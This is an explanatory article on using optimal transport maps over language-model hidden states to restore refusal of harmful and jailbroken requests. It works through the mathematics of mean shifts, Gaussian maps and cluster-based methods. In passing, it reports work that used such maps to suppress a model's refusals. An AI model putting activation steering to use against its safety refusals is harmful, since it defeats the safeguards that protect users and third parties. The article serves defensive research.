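# Optimal transport maps over hidden states as a defence against harmful inputs

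## What does an optimal transport map do to a model's hidden states?

An optimal transport map is a function that turns one probability distribution into another while moving the probability as short a distance as possible on average. In the last few years, researchers have begun to use these maps in large language models to move hidden states, the vectors a model computes as it turns a prompt into a reply. A map might defend against harmful requests, without any retraining, by moving the vectors they produce to a region from which the model replies safely.

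### Hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most models. Each layer updates every token's vector, using that vector and those of the tokens before it. The updated vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. Later layers receive the prompt only through hidden states, so changing the hidden states at layer 12 changes all the input to layer 13.

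Each hidden state in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, has 2,304 coordinates, and larger models use more. A prompt produces one hidden state per token at every layer, so anyone comparing prompts has to decide which to keep. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, keep the hidden state of the last token, just before the reply begins. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, average over all the tokens, which they found more robust. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, compares averages and last tokens with a third option that treats each content token as a separate point, up to sixteen per text. The choice matters later because, in Makarov's experiments, a map acts on every individual token during generation even when Makarov has fitted it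 on averages, which usually spread less widely than the tokens that go into them.

Once each prompt is represented by a single vector, three hundred prompts become three hundred points in a 2,304-dimensional space. Harmful prompts form one cloud of points and harmless prompts another. Each cloud is a sample from the distribution of hidden states over all the prompts of that kind that users might send. A transport map moves a starting distribution onto a destination distribution. Papers usually call these the source and target.

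### Refusal, jailbreaks and steering

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for working instructions to make a weapon. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse, for instance by framing the request as part of a story or a made-up professional role. Over-refusal is the opposite failure, where the model refuses a benign request, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer process. A defence has to limit both failures, because a model that refuses everything resists every jailbreak but is useless.

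Steering changes a model's behaviour by changing its hidden states while it runs, without changing its weights. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) defines a steering function as one that transforms the hidden states of text with an unwanted property and leaves the rest unchanged. This requires a way to tell the two kinds of text apart, but many methods skip that step and apply the same change to all text.

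The simplest change is the mean shift. One takes the average hidden state of the starting set, $m_{\text{start}}$, and that of the destination set, $m_{\text{dest}}$, and adds the difference to each state:

$$T(x) = x + (m_{\text{dest}} - m_{\text{start}}).$$

Singh and colleagues supplied a missing justification for this recipe by showing that it changes the states as little as any affine steering function (one that multiplies by a matrix and adds a vector) that makes the two averages equal, measured by mean squared distance. Mean shifts also work well in practice, and Makarov calls them a strong baseline.

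The weakness of constant shifts is that they match only the averages. Rodríguez and colleagues measured single activations in Gemma-2-2B and found different standard deviations on toxic and non-toxic sentences. A constant shift moves a wide distribution to the right place but leaves it too wide, so some states land where the model rarely or never had states in training. It is hard to predict what the later layers do with such states. Optimal transport instead requires the whole moved distribution to match the destination distribution.

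### The transport problem

In 1781 the French mathematician Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of sand into a ditch of equal volume with the least effort. Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024), in *Statistical Optimal Transport*, restate the question in terms of probability. Let $\mu$ be the starting distribution (the pile) and $\nu$ the destination distribution (the ditch). A transport map $T$ assigns to each location $x$ a new location $T(x)$. If $X$ is a random draw from $\mu$, then $T(X)$ has some distribution of its own, which mathematicians call the push-forward of $\mu$ by $T$ and write $T_\#\mu$. The map does its job when $T_\#\mu = \nu$. Of all the maps that do so, Monge wanted the one with the least transport cost, the average distance travelled:

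$$\min_{T:\,T_\#\mu=\nu} \int \|T(x)-x\|\,\mu(dx).$$

Sometimes no map can move the sand as required. If all the sand sits at 0 and the ditch needs half of it at −1 and half at 1, a function fails because it can send the point 0 to only one place. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich solved this problem in 1942 by allowing sand from one location to split. His version looks for a coupling $\gamma$ instead of a map. A coupling is a joint distribution of starting points and end points. For finite clouds it is a table with a row for each starting point and a column for each destination. Each entry is the probability moved from one to the other, and the row totals must match $\mu$ and the column totals $\nu$. A coupling always exists, because each starting point can be spread over all the destinations in proportion to their weight.

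The least cost over all couplings also measures how far apart two distributions are. For $p \geq 1$ the Wasserstein distance is

$$W_p(\mu,\nu) = \min_{\gamma}\left(\int \|x-y\|^p\,\gamma(dx,dy)\right)^{1/p}.$$

$W_1$ is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, and $W_2$ is the square root of the least average squared distance. Suppose both distributions occupy the same two points, ten units apart, with probabilities of 50% and 50% in one and 70% and 30% in the other. A fifth of the probability has to move ten units, so $W_1$ is $0.2 \times 10 = 2$. $W_2$ is $\sqrt{0.2 \times 100}$, or about 4.5, because squaring gives long moves more weight.

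Splitting is unnecessary in many cases. Brenier's theorem, which Chewi and colleagues prove, applies to squared distance and any starting distribution that has a density, so no single point has positive probability. An optimal coupling then sends each starting point to exactly one place, and this map is the gradient of a convex function. Such a gradient is the many-dimensional counterpart of an increasing function. Under this map, swapping destinations among any handful of starting points never reduces the total squared distance.

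Makarov points out that if two clouds of hidden states are Gaussian with equal covariances (the same size, shape and orientation), the optimal transport map between them is a translation by the difference of their means. Steering by a mean shift is therefore full optimal transport in this case. For other clouds the two methods differ, and most methods in this literature try to reduce the difference.

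### The one-dimensional map on five numbers

On a line the optimal map has an explicit formula. Let $F_\mu(x)$ be the cumulative distribution function of the starting distribution, the share of it that lies at or below $x$. Let $Q_\nu(u)$ be the quantile function of the destination, the smallest value with at least a share $u$ of the destination at or below it. When the starting distribution has a density, the map is

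$$T(x) = Q_\nu(F_\mu(x)).$$

The map sends $x$ to the destination value that has the same rank as $x$ has in the starting distribution. For two samples of equal size without ties, this means sorting both lists and pairing their values in order.

Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state takes the values 0, 2, 3, 5 and 10 on five harmful prompts, and 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 on five harmless ones. Three of the five values from the harmful prompts are at or below 3, so $F_\mu(3) = 3/5$. The map therefore sends 3 to 8, the smallest value from the harmless prompts with three fifths of those values at or below it.

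| Starting value | Rank | Optimal map | Distance moved | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/5 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 2/5 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 3/5 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| 5 | 4/5 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| 10 | 5/5 | 10 | 0 | 14 |

The average distance is 4, which is $W_1$. The squared distances average 20.4, so $W_2$ is about 4.5. Pairing the lists in the opposite order would also produce the destination values exactly, but the average distance would be 5.6. The mean shift adds 4 to every value, because the starting mean is 4 and the destination mean is 8. It matches the destination mean but puts two of the five values, 4 and 14, outside the range of 6 to 10 that the harmless prompts occupy.

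The map in this example is limited because it pairs prompts by rank alone. It moves the prompt with value 3 to the value of a harmless prompt that may be unrelated to it. The formula also gives no usable answer for a new prompt with a value of −5, which is below every value in the sample.

### Thousands of dimensions, a few hundred prompts

In one dimension, a few hundred samples are enough to use the method. The $W_1$ distance between a distribution and a sample of $n$ points from it shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. Chewi and colleagues show that in $d \geq 3$ dimensions, this distance can shrink as slowly as $n^{-1/d}$.

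Their proof of the lower bound takes a uniform distribution over a cube in $d$ dimensions, with sides of length 1, and divides the cube into $2n$ equal cells. A sample of $n$ points can occupy at most half of the cells, so the probability in the empty cells has to travel a distance that scales with the side of a cell, which is $(2n)^{-1/d}$. With 500 points in 2,304 dimensions, that side is 0.997, almost the full width of the cube. A billion points would reduce it only to 0.991. Even in ten dimensions, halving the error takes about a thousand times as much data. Every method of estimating a distribution from $n$ points does about this badly on some distribution.

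These are worst-case results, and the rate may be better for hidden states. It depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, so if the states of harmful prompts lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the relevant dimension is ten. Whether they do has to be checked for each model.

An optimal pairing computed from 500 starting states and 500 destination states covers only those 500 starting states. One remedy is to send each new state to the destination paired with its nearest neighbour among the 500 starting states. Chewi and colleagues note that statistical theory offers nothing better than this rule without some assumption about the map's smoothness. For a language model the rule would be crude, because it would replace the hidden state of every new prompt with one of 500 stored states and lose whatever was specific to the new prompt at that position.

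The solution is to search a smaller family of maps. If a fixed number of parameters describes the family and the true map belongs to it, the squared error falls at nearly the rate $1/n$ under suitable regularity conditions, whatever the dimension. However, the search cannot find a map outside the family, no matter how much data one collects. The fixed number of parameters can also be large. For example, a full covariance matrix in 2,304 dimensions has more than 2.6 million distinct entries.

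Rodríguez and colleagues worked with hundreds of samples and cite this problem as a reason for caution. They fit a separate one-dimensional map to each coordinate, which makes the estimate manageable but ignores the relations between coordinates. For example, a starting cloud might have points at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and a destination cloud might have points at (0, 1) and (1, 0). Each coordinate has the same distribution in both clouds, so a coordinate-by-coordinate map moves nothing, even though the clouds share no points.

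High dimension also makes it hard to test on fresh prompts whether the states moved by a fitted map follow the destination distribution. A test based on $W_1$ needs a sample size exponential in the dimension to have reasonable power, so finding no difference on a few hundred prompts is weak evidence that the distributions match.

### The hope behind the defence

*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes optimal transport as a principled way to define the "least disruptive" transformation that aligns two distributions of hidden states, such as those for refusal and for compliance. The hope for a defence is that the map will move the hidden states of harmful inputs to where the later layers behave safely, while changing little else. Side effects are a concern with existing methods. Dalili and colleagues found that several strong steering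 methods made models more truthful on one test but substantially lowered their scores in general knowledge and school mathematics.

A property of $W_1$ gives the first part some mathematical support. If two distributions are within $\varepsilon$ of each other in $W_1$, then any function whose value changes by no more than the distance between its inputs has averages over the two that differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose the function scores how harmful a reply the later layers produce from a given hidden state. A close match would then guarantee an average harm close to that of the destination. This step is an inference, and three things weaken it. Deep networks can turn a small change in a hidden state into a large change in output, which multiplies the bound by a constant that may be enormous. The later layers also read the states of other tokens, so the reply doesn't depend on one hidden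 state alone. And the guarantee covers only the average harm, which can be low even if one reply in a thousand is as harmful as it could be.

The second part depends on the assumption that nearby hidden states carry similar content. Transport minimises how far the vectors move, but if the assumption is false, even a short move could change the content of a request.

Few experiments directly measure whether optimal transport maps can defend a model against harmful inputs. Most experiments with these maps concern toxic language or truthfulness. Abdullaev and colleagues did study jailbreaking, but as attackers, and they scored their maps by the success of the attack. Their results are evidence that transport can suppress refusal, but they don't show that it can restore refusal when a jailbreak has suppressed it.

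Three problems can undermine even a perfectly fitted map. Two of them have names in domain adaptation, the study of when a classifier that works on one distribution (the training domain) still works on a different one it meets in use (the deployment domain). *Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift* (Rakotomamonjy, Flamary and colleagues, 2021) explains why aligning the overall distributions is not enough when both of these problems are present.

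- **Conditional mismatch:** the map can match the two clouds perfectly and still pair a state that calls for refusal with one that calls for an answer.
- **Label shift:** the share of harmful inputs in use can differ from the share in the data behind the map, so that an exact match of the overall distributions forces some states across the line between refusing and answering.
- **An attacker who chooses the input:** everything that transport theory promises concerns inputs drawn from the starting distribution, and someone who writes a jailbreak is free to look for one that lies outside it.

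## How are the simplest transport maps fitted and run inside a model?

Most transport maps used inside language models are affine, meaning they have the form $T(x) = Wx + b$. The matrix $W$ rescales or mixes the coordinates of a hidden state, and the vector $b$ shifts it. The maps differ mainly in how tightly $W$ is constrained, and a few hundred prompts are enough to reliably estimate only the more constrained ones.

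### The mean shift

In the mean shift, $W$ is fixed as the identity matrix. Singh and colleagues prove in their Proposition 4.1 that, of all the affine maps that match the averages, the mean shift changes the hidden states least.

Let $m_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ be the average and the covariance matrix of the starting states, and $m_1$ and $\Sigma_1$ those of the destination states. A covariance matrix lists the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. If $T$ moves the average from $m_0$ to $m_1$, then

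$$\mathbb{E}\|T(X)-X\|^2 = \|m_1-m_0\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\big[(W-I)\,\Sigma_0\,(W-I)^\top\big].$$

The first term is the same for every map that matches the averages. The second is the variance of the displacement, which is zero when all the states move by the same vector. Another choice of $W$ can have the same transport cost as the identity only if it differs from the identity solely along directions in which the starting states never vary. Non-affine maps can't have a lower cost, because their cost splits into a squared average and a variance in the same way.

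Nora Belrose and colleagues proved in 2023 that two groups of states have equal averages exactly when no linear classifier can tell them apart better than a constant guess. Singh and colleagues build on this theorem. A mean shift makes the averages equal, so a linear classifier can't separate the shifted harmful prompts from the harmless ones. But the later layers of a language model are not linear and may still respond to a difference in spread or correlation.

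### The Gaussian map

The next step is to match the covariances as well. The map is

$$T(x) = m_1 + A(x-m_0), \qquad A = \Sigma_0^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_0^{1/2}\,\Sigma_1\,\Sigma_0^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_0^{-1/2}.$$

Here $\Sigma^{1/2}$ is the matrix square root, the symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues whose square is $\Sigma$. In one dimension, $A$ equals $\sigma_1/\sigma_0$, the ratio of the standard deviations.

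Many matrices turn $\Sigma_0$ into $\Sigma_1$, because the transformation can include different rotations. $A$ is the one that only stretches and shrinks along perpendicular axes. This makes $T$ the gradient of a convex function, as Brenier's theorem requires of an optimal map.

If both clouds are Gaussian, this map turns one exactly into the other with the smallest average squared displacement. Singh and colleagues show (Proposition 4.2) that for any two distributions with finite, full-rank covariances, $T$ is still the affine map that matches averages and covariances with the smallest mean squared displacement. It may not match other features of the distributions. If harmful prompts form one cluster and harmless prompts form two, an affine map will still produce one cluster, and its centre may lie in the gap between the two harmless ones.

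When the covariances are equal, $A$ is the identity and the map reduces to a mean shift. Abdullaev and colleagues therefore take the success of mean shifts as a sign that covariances are often similar in practice. They recommend the full map when the covariances differ a lot.

Singh and colleagues ran both maps on the last layer's hidden state in GPT-2 large each time the model produced a token, moving the state only if it was closer to $m_0$ than to $m_1$. This crude rule worked better for them than a trained classifier. They had fitted the maps only on the final tokens of complete sentences but applied them during generation, and they suggest that this mismatch may explain why the maps reduced toxicity less than the best methods.

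### Activation Transport: one line per coordinate

Activation Transport, a method from Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple, maps each coordinate separately and so avoids the matrix $A$. Each map is a straight line, $T(a) = \omega a + \beta$, which is equivalent to allowing $W$ only diagonal entries.

For one coordinate, the fit starts with $n$ sentences of each kind and one number per sentence, the coordinate's average over all the tokens. Instead of storing the optimal pairing of the two sorted lists, Rodríguez and colleagues draw the best straight line through it, by choosing the $\omega$ and $\beta$ that minimise

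$$\sum_i \big(b_{(i)} - \omega a_{(i)} - \beta\big)^2,$$

where $a_{(i)}$ and $b_{(i)}$ are the $i$-th smallest starting and destination values. Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives $\beta = m_b - \omega m_a$, where $m_a$ and $m_b$ are the two averages. Substitute this back and write $\tilde a_{(i)}$ and $\tilde b_{(i)}$ for the values minus their averages. The derivative with respect to $\omega$ is then zero when

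$$\omega = \frac{\sum_i \tilde a_{(i)}\,\tilde b_{(i)}}{\sum_i \tilde a_{(i)}^2}.$$

If the starting values are $A = (1, 2, 3)$ and the destination values are $B = (4, 6, 8)$, the averages are 2 and 6, and the centred lists are $(-1, 0, 1)$ and $(-2, 0, 2)$. The numerator is $2 + 0 + 2 = 4$ and the denominator is $1 + 0 + 1 = 2$, so the slope is 2 and the intercept is $6 - 2 \times 2 = 2$. The map sends 1, 2 and 3 to 4, 6 and 8.

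The 2024 preprint by Rodríguez and colleagues has a misprint that puts the destination values in the denominator. This would give a slope of $4/8 = 0.5$ and map the three values to 5.5, 6 and 6.5. The version published in 2025 uses the starting values, as the derivation requires.

The straight line is usually not exact. Its slope equals $\sigma_1/\sigma_0$ times the correlation between the two sorted lists, and that correlation is 1 only if the lists differ only by a shift and a scale. In the earlier example, the values were 0, 2, 3, 5 and 10 on harmful prompts and 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 on harmless ones. The slope is $23/58$, or about 0.40, and the intercept is about 6.41, so the five harmful prompts land at 6.4, 7.2, 7.6, 8.4 and 10.4. These values are slightly less spread out than the harmless ones, but they match them much better than those from the mean shift, which ranged from 4 to 14.

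Rodríguez and colleagues justify straight-line maps by observing that, in current models, individual coordinates mostly have distributions with one peak. They do not cover coordinates with several peaks, which would need curved maps.

### Strength and range

Activation Transport has a strength $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$T_\lambda(a) = (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\,T(a).$$

At 0 the state stays where it is, and at 1 it moves all the way to the map's output. At 0.5, the map from the worked example sends 1, 2 and 3 to 2.5, 4 and 5.5.

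Many earlier methods multiply a fixed vector by a strength that has no natural upper limit, so users have to search for a good value each time. One of these methods shifts states along a direction found by a linear classifier. Its best strength for reducing toxicity was 8 in Gemma-2-2B and 3 in Llama-3-8B, and for truthfulness it was 2 in both. Activation Transport worked best at 1 in all four cases, as one would expect if full transport is the right amount. A plain mean shift also worked best at 1 in these tests, but it needed about 2.5 to make Gemma write about a given topic.

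The second safeguard limits the range of values that the map moves. With hundreds of samples, the fitted line is least reliable at the edges of the data, and beyond them it is extrapolation. When the aim is to suppress a behaviour, Rodríguez and colleagues therefore move a coordinate only if its value lies between the smallest and largest starting values in the sample. This is a simple support gate, a rule that weakens or switches off a map on inputs unlike the data used to fit it. They compared several ranges on Gemma-2-2B, from the middle fifth of the data to no limit. Among the settings that kept the damage to the model's predictions of ordinary text within a set limit, the observed range reduced toxicity most.

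The rule applies to each coordinate separately, so it can move some coordinates of a hidden state and leave others unchanged. A new value drawn from the same distribution as 500 samples falls outside their range with probability $2/501$. For a typical prompt from that distribution, about nine of Gemma's 2,304 coordinates would therefore be left unchanged at each layer. The number is probably higher during generation, when the map acts on individual tokens.

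The map also jumps at the edge of the range where it applies. In the five-number example, it moves 0 to 6.4 but leaves −0.1 unchanged. Leaving unfamiliar benign prompts alone also means that a harmful prompt that differs a lot from the fitted ones passes through largely unchanged.

Inside the range, Activation Transport doesn't check whether a prompt is harmful, so the map from the five-number example also changes harmless prompts. It compresses their values from 6–10 to 8.8–10.4.

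### From one layer to the next

Each layer feeds the next, so fitting every layer's map on the unmodified model can make the same correction twice. In a model whose second layer copies the first, the starting average might be 2 and the destination average 6. Mean shifts fitted to both layers at the same time would each add 4, so the starting average would end up at 10 instead of 6.

Activation Transport instead fits the first layer's maps, runs the sentences again with those maps applied, fits the second layer's maps on the resulting states, and so on through the model. In the toy model, the starting states would reach the second layer at 6 and need no further shift.

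The paper's formal definition, however, passes the destination sentences through the earlier maps too. In the toy model, they would reach the second layer at 10, and the second map would again add 4. A definition that didn't pass them through the earlier maps would avoid this.

Fitting the maps in order had little measured benefit. In the normalisation layers of Gemma-2-2B, toxicity was 0.56% when the maps were fitted in order and 0.65% when they were fitted simultaneously, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

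*LinEAS* (2025), also from Apple, describes a method that fits the affine maps of all layers jointly. It adds up the one-dimensional Wasserstein distances between moved and destination values over every layer and coordinate, then adjusts the slopes and intercepts by gradient descent to reduce the total. A penalty on the size and number of the changes leaves many coordinates untouched. Fitting requires gradients through the model, whereas Activation Transport needs only forward passes and sorting.

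Both methods need few computing resources to run. Activation Transport stores two numbers per coordinate, which comes to 0.91 megabytes for the 52 normalisation layers of Gemma-2-2B, and the range rule doubles that. Full matrices for the same layers would take about 1.1 gigabytes in total.

If $\lambda$ is fixed, the map can even disappear into the model's weights. Suppose the steered value comes out of a linear step $\gamma a + \delta$. Applying $T_\lambda$ afterwards gives another linear step,

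$$\tilde\omega\gamma\,a + (\tilde\omega\delta + \lambda\beta), \qquad \tilde\omega = 1 + \lambda(\omega - 1),$$

so one can overwrite the old parameters and run the model at its original speed. This trick doesn't work together with the range rule, or with a test for harmfulness like the one Singh and colleagues use, because a map that switches off for some inputs is no longer affine.

### What separate coordinates miss

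A Gaussian example shows how much a map can leave undone by ignoring correlations. Take two coordinates with average 0 and variance 1 in both distributions. Their correlation is 0.9 among the starting states and −0.9 among the destination states:

$$\Sigma_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9\\ -0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each coordinate has the same mean and variance in the source and target distributions, so when both are Gaussian, Activation Transport fits a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The mean shift is also zero, so neither method changes the hidden states.

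The clouds are nevertheless very different. The starting cloud is long and thin along the diagonal $(1, 1)$, with variance 1.9 along it and 0.1 across it. The destination cloud is long and thin along the other diagonal, $(1, -1)$. The Gaussian map shrinks the first diagonal by a factor of $\sqrt{0.1/1.9} \approx 0.23$ and stretches the second by $\sqrt{1.9/0.1} \approx 4.36$:

$$A \approx \begin{pmatrix} 2.29 & -2.06\\ -2.06 & 2.29\end{pmatrix}.$$

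The $W_2$ distance between the two clouds is about 1.5, slightly more than the typical distance of a state from the centre. Activation Transport does not reduce the $W_2$ distance at all.

| Map | What it matches | Distinct numbers per layer with 2,304 coordinates | Effect in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | Averages | 2,304 | None |
| Activation Transport | Averages and, approximately, the spread of each coordinate | 4,608 | None |
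| Gaussian map | Averages and all covariances | About 2.66 million | Exact match |

The large stretch factor is also a risk, because it is the square root of the ratio of a larger variance to a smaller one, and the smaller one is hard to estimate. If the estimate for the thin direction were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the stretch would rise from 4.36 to about 6.2, and the map would also multiply every irrelevant difference between prompts along that direction by about 6.2.

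### 500 samples in 4,096 dimensions

The hidden states of many mid-sized models have 4,096 coordinates. A covariance matrix estimated from only 500 hidden states of that size is singular, meaning it has no inverse, so the $\Sigma_0^{-1/2}$ used in the formula for $A$ doesn't exist.

Three points in ordinary space always lie in a plane, so their sample variance perpendicular to that plane is zero, whatever distribution they came from. Similarly, the deviations of 500 points from their average span at most 499 directions. In the remaining 3,597 or more directions, the estimated variance is exactly zero, and the formula divides by the square root of that variance.

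Variance estimates are still poor when there are just enough samples to avoid estimates of exactly zero. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and there are twice as many samples as dimensions. The estimated variances will range from about 0.09 to 2.9, by a standard result on random matrices. A Gaussian map between two such samples would stretch and shrink states considerably, even though the correct map would leave them unchanged.

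One remedy is to reduce the dimension first. In their experiments on gender bias, Singh and colleagues reduced the states of Llama-2-7B to 768 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of largest variance. Even 768 would be too many for 500 samples, so a defence fitted on that little data would need far fewer dimensions. The map does not match the distributions along the discarded directions.

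Another option is to add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to every variance, so that none is zero. This is safe along directions in which neither sample varies, because the stretch there is 1. But 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts generally span different directions. Along an axis where the harmful sample has no variance and the harmless one has variance $v$, the stretch is roughly $\sqrt{v/\varepsilon}$, which is 100 when $v = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$. A pseudo-inverse, which replaces the inverse of a zero variance with zero, avoids this large stretch by ignoring such directions.

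One can also formulate the problem so that more data is available. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) uses only one large covariance matrix, that of hidden states in general. The paper estimates this matrix from 50,000 samples of broad text, which takes under half an hour for a model with 14 billion parameters, and uses a pseudo-inverse to handle any directions in which the samples don't vary. Only the part specific to a concept comes from about 1,000 prompts. The Gaussian map can't use this shortcut because it needs a separate covariance for harmful prompts, which are harder to collect in large numbers.

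### Erasing a concept or replacing it

The methods so far replace one kind of state with another. A neighbouring line of work erases the difference between them. LEACE, the 2023 method of Belrose and colleagues, looks for the smallest affine change after which the states have no linear relation to a label $Z$, such as harmful or harmless:

$$\min_{A,\,b}\ \mathbb{E}\|AX+b-X\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \operatorname{Cov}(AX+b,\,Z)=0.$$

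($A$ stands for any matrix here, not the one in the Gaussian map.)

Suppose harmful prompts average 2 on some coordinate and harmless prompts average 6, with equal numbers of each. Steering with a mean shift moves the harmful prompts to an average of 6. Erasure moves both groups to an average of 4.

Singh and colleagues argue that erasure is unsuitable for reducing toxicity, because a model that can no longer tell toxic from non-toxic text might produce more toxic text. The same argument applies to refusal, since a model that can't distinguish harmful from harmless requests has no basis for refusing only the harmful ones.

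Gaintseva and colleagues prove that a common steering technique is equivalent to the erasure method LEACE when the states have mean zero and identity covariance. The technique removes the component of a state $h$ along a unit vector $s$ by computing $h - \langle h, s\rangle s$. Subtracting the component twice, $h - 2\langle h, s\rangle s$, reflects the state and reverses its relation to the label. The general version, LEACE-Switch, swaps the two groups. In the example, it would move harmful prompts to 6 and harmless prompts to 2, so it is unsuitable as a defence.

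MidSteer is meant to move states in one direction only. It uses two labels, $Z_1$ for the concept to replace and $Z_2$ for its replacement, and finds the smallest affine change for which

$$\operatorname{Cov}(AX+b,\,Z_1) = \operatorname{Cov}(X,\,Z_2).$$

The solution is easiest to read after whitening, a rescaling that makes the overall covariance the identity. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the covariances of the whitened states with the two labels. A centred state $y$ then moves to

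$$y + \frac{c_1\cdot y}{\|c_1\|^2}\,(c_2-c_1).$$

The map sends a state along $c_1$ onto $c_2$ and leaves a state perpendicular to $c_1$ unchanged. So the replacement concept stays intact to the extent that $c_2$ is perpendicular to $c_1$.

Gaintseva and colleagues tested this by turning horses into motorcycles in the image generator SDXL. All the methods converted horses about equally well. When the prompt already asked for a motorcycle, LEACE-Switch lowered the score for how well the image matched "motorcycle" from 70.7 to 53.3, while MidSteer left it at 70.7. In a language model, the simple reflection turned a requested story about a motorcycle into one about a stallion named Max.

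The advantage disappears if the two labels cover all the data. If every prompt is either harmful or harmless, then $c_2 = -c_1$ and the MidSteer formula becomes the swap. A defence built on MidSteer would therefore need plenty of text that belongs to neither label. It would also need a narrower destination than "everything that isn't harmful", such as the states that precede a polite refusal.

MidSteer controls only the linear relation between states and labels. Unlike the Gaussian map, it is not designed to give the moved states the spread or correlations of the destination states.

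### Reweighted data and diffusion models

All these fits weight every example equally, although some toxic comments are much clearer examples of toxicity than others. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) gives the clearer examples more weight. It uses influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if one example counted for more in training. An example scores highly if it would make completions that express the concept more likely, relative to completions that don't, with little change to the model's other predictions. Each example gets a separate score at each layer, and a temperature setting controls how strongly the weights favour high-scoring examples.

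Unequal weights change the pairing, because one heavy value may have to pair with several light ones. Suppose the destination values in the earlier example, with $A = (1, 2, 3)$ and $B = (4, 6, 8)$, have weights of 50%, 25% and 25%. The starting value 1 then pairs entirely with 4, 2 splits evenly between 4 and 6, and 3 splits one quarter to 6 and three quarters to 8. The slope is still the covariance of the pairs divided by the variance of the starting values. It falls from 2 to 1.75, while the intercept stays at 2. To suppress a concept, Dixon and colleagues weight the starting values instead.

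The effect of reweighting depends on how the maps are fitted. With the closed-form fit of Activation Transport, reweighting usually lowered toxicity further but badly damaged the model's general ability. With the joint fit of LinEAS, the model kept most of that ability. When Dixon and colleagues tried to make Llama-3.2-3B write about everyday objects, the closed-form fit with reweighting succeeded in 3% of texts, against 25% without it, and the model lost most of its ability to predict ordinary text. This may be because concentrating the weight on a few examples shrinks an already small sample. Leaving the first and last layers unchanged made the models more stable but weakened the steering.

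Researchers have also applied affine maps to masked diffusion language models, which start with a reply that is all blanks and fill in the tokens over several rounds. In *An Optimal Transport View of Activation Steering In Masked Diffusion Models* (2026), Lek and colleagues fitted maps that match averages and covariances in three such models. The maps raised accuracy at following instructions by 6.5 to 11.9 percentage points and added no overhead when the models ran.

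A masked diffusion model can fill its blanks in different orders, whereas a left-to-right model finalises its tokens in a fixed order. *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation* (2026) treats the choice of order as a separate means of steering, which a map over hidden states doesn't control directly.

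## How do newer maps adapt to each input?

An affine map applies the same matrix and vector to every hidden state, which suits harmful prompts best if they form a single cloud. Abdullaev and colleagues found signs that they form several. They split the last-token hidden states of harmful prompts in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into ten groups with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of compact clusters. Each cluster had a recognisable theme, such as malware, fraud, misinformation or bomb-making. However, k-means returns as many clusters as one asks for, and some may reflect phrasing as much as subject. For example, all four prompts listed for the fraud cluster begin with "Outline a".

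### Two clusters and one average shift

Suppose harmful prompts form two clusters of equal size in two dimensions, with requests for malware centred at (0, 0) and requests for self-harm methods at (10, 0). The destination also has two clusters. The states that precede a refusal to write malware are centred at (0, 6), and those that precede a supportive reply about self-harm are centred at (16, 0).

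The malware cluster needs a shift of (0, 6) and the self-harm cluster a shift of (6, 0). The mean of the two shifts, (3, 3), moves the clusters to (3, 3) and (13, 3). Each started 6 units from its target and ends about 4.2 units away.

An affine map with a full matrix can send both centres to the right places. But the centres start 10 units apart and end about 17 apart, so the map also has to stretch each cluster by a factor of about 1.7 along the line between the centres. Affine maps send midpoints to midpoints, so a third cluster at (5, 0) would land at (8, 3), wherever it should go.

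### CHaRS: a transport plan between clusters

CHaRS, the method of Abdullaev and colleagues, models each distribution as a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of several Gaussians. Optimal transport between two mixtures has no closed formula in general, so the method builds on a 2020 result by Julie Delon and Agnès Desolneux, who allowed only couplings that are themselves Gaussian mixtures. This restriction reduces the problem to a small transport problem, which determines how much of each starting cluster goes to each destination cluster, and a Gaussian map for each pair of clusters, which moves the points between them. The solution may not be optimal among all couplings.

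Abdullaev and colleagues had 416 harmful prompts, so ten clusters contain about 42 each. That is far too few to estimate covariances in thousands of dimensions. CHaRS therefore assumes that paired clusters have equal covariances, which reduces each Gaussian map to a translation $v_{ij} = b_j - a_i$ from the centre of starting cluster $i$ to the centre of destination cluster $j$. A variant with separate variances for each cluster did worse in their tests.

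To pair the clusters, CHaRS looks for the table $P$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\|a_i-b_j\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\log P_{ij},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability moved from cluster $i$ to cluster $j$. The first term is the transport cost. The second favours plans that spread each cluster over several destinations, and it makes the problem easy to solve with the Sinkhorn algorithm. The algorithm starts from a table with entries $e^{-\|a_i-b_j\|^2/\lambda}$, which are large for nearby clusters. It rescales every row to the correct total, then every column, and repeats until both are right.

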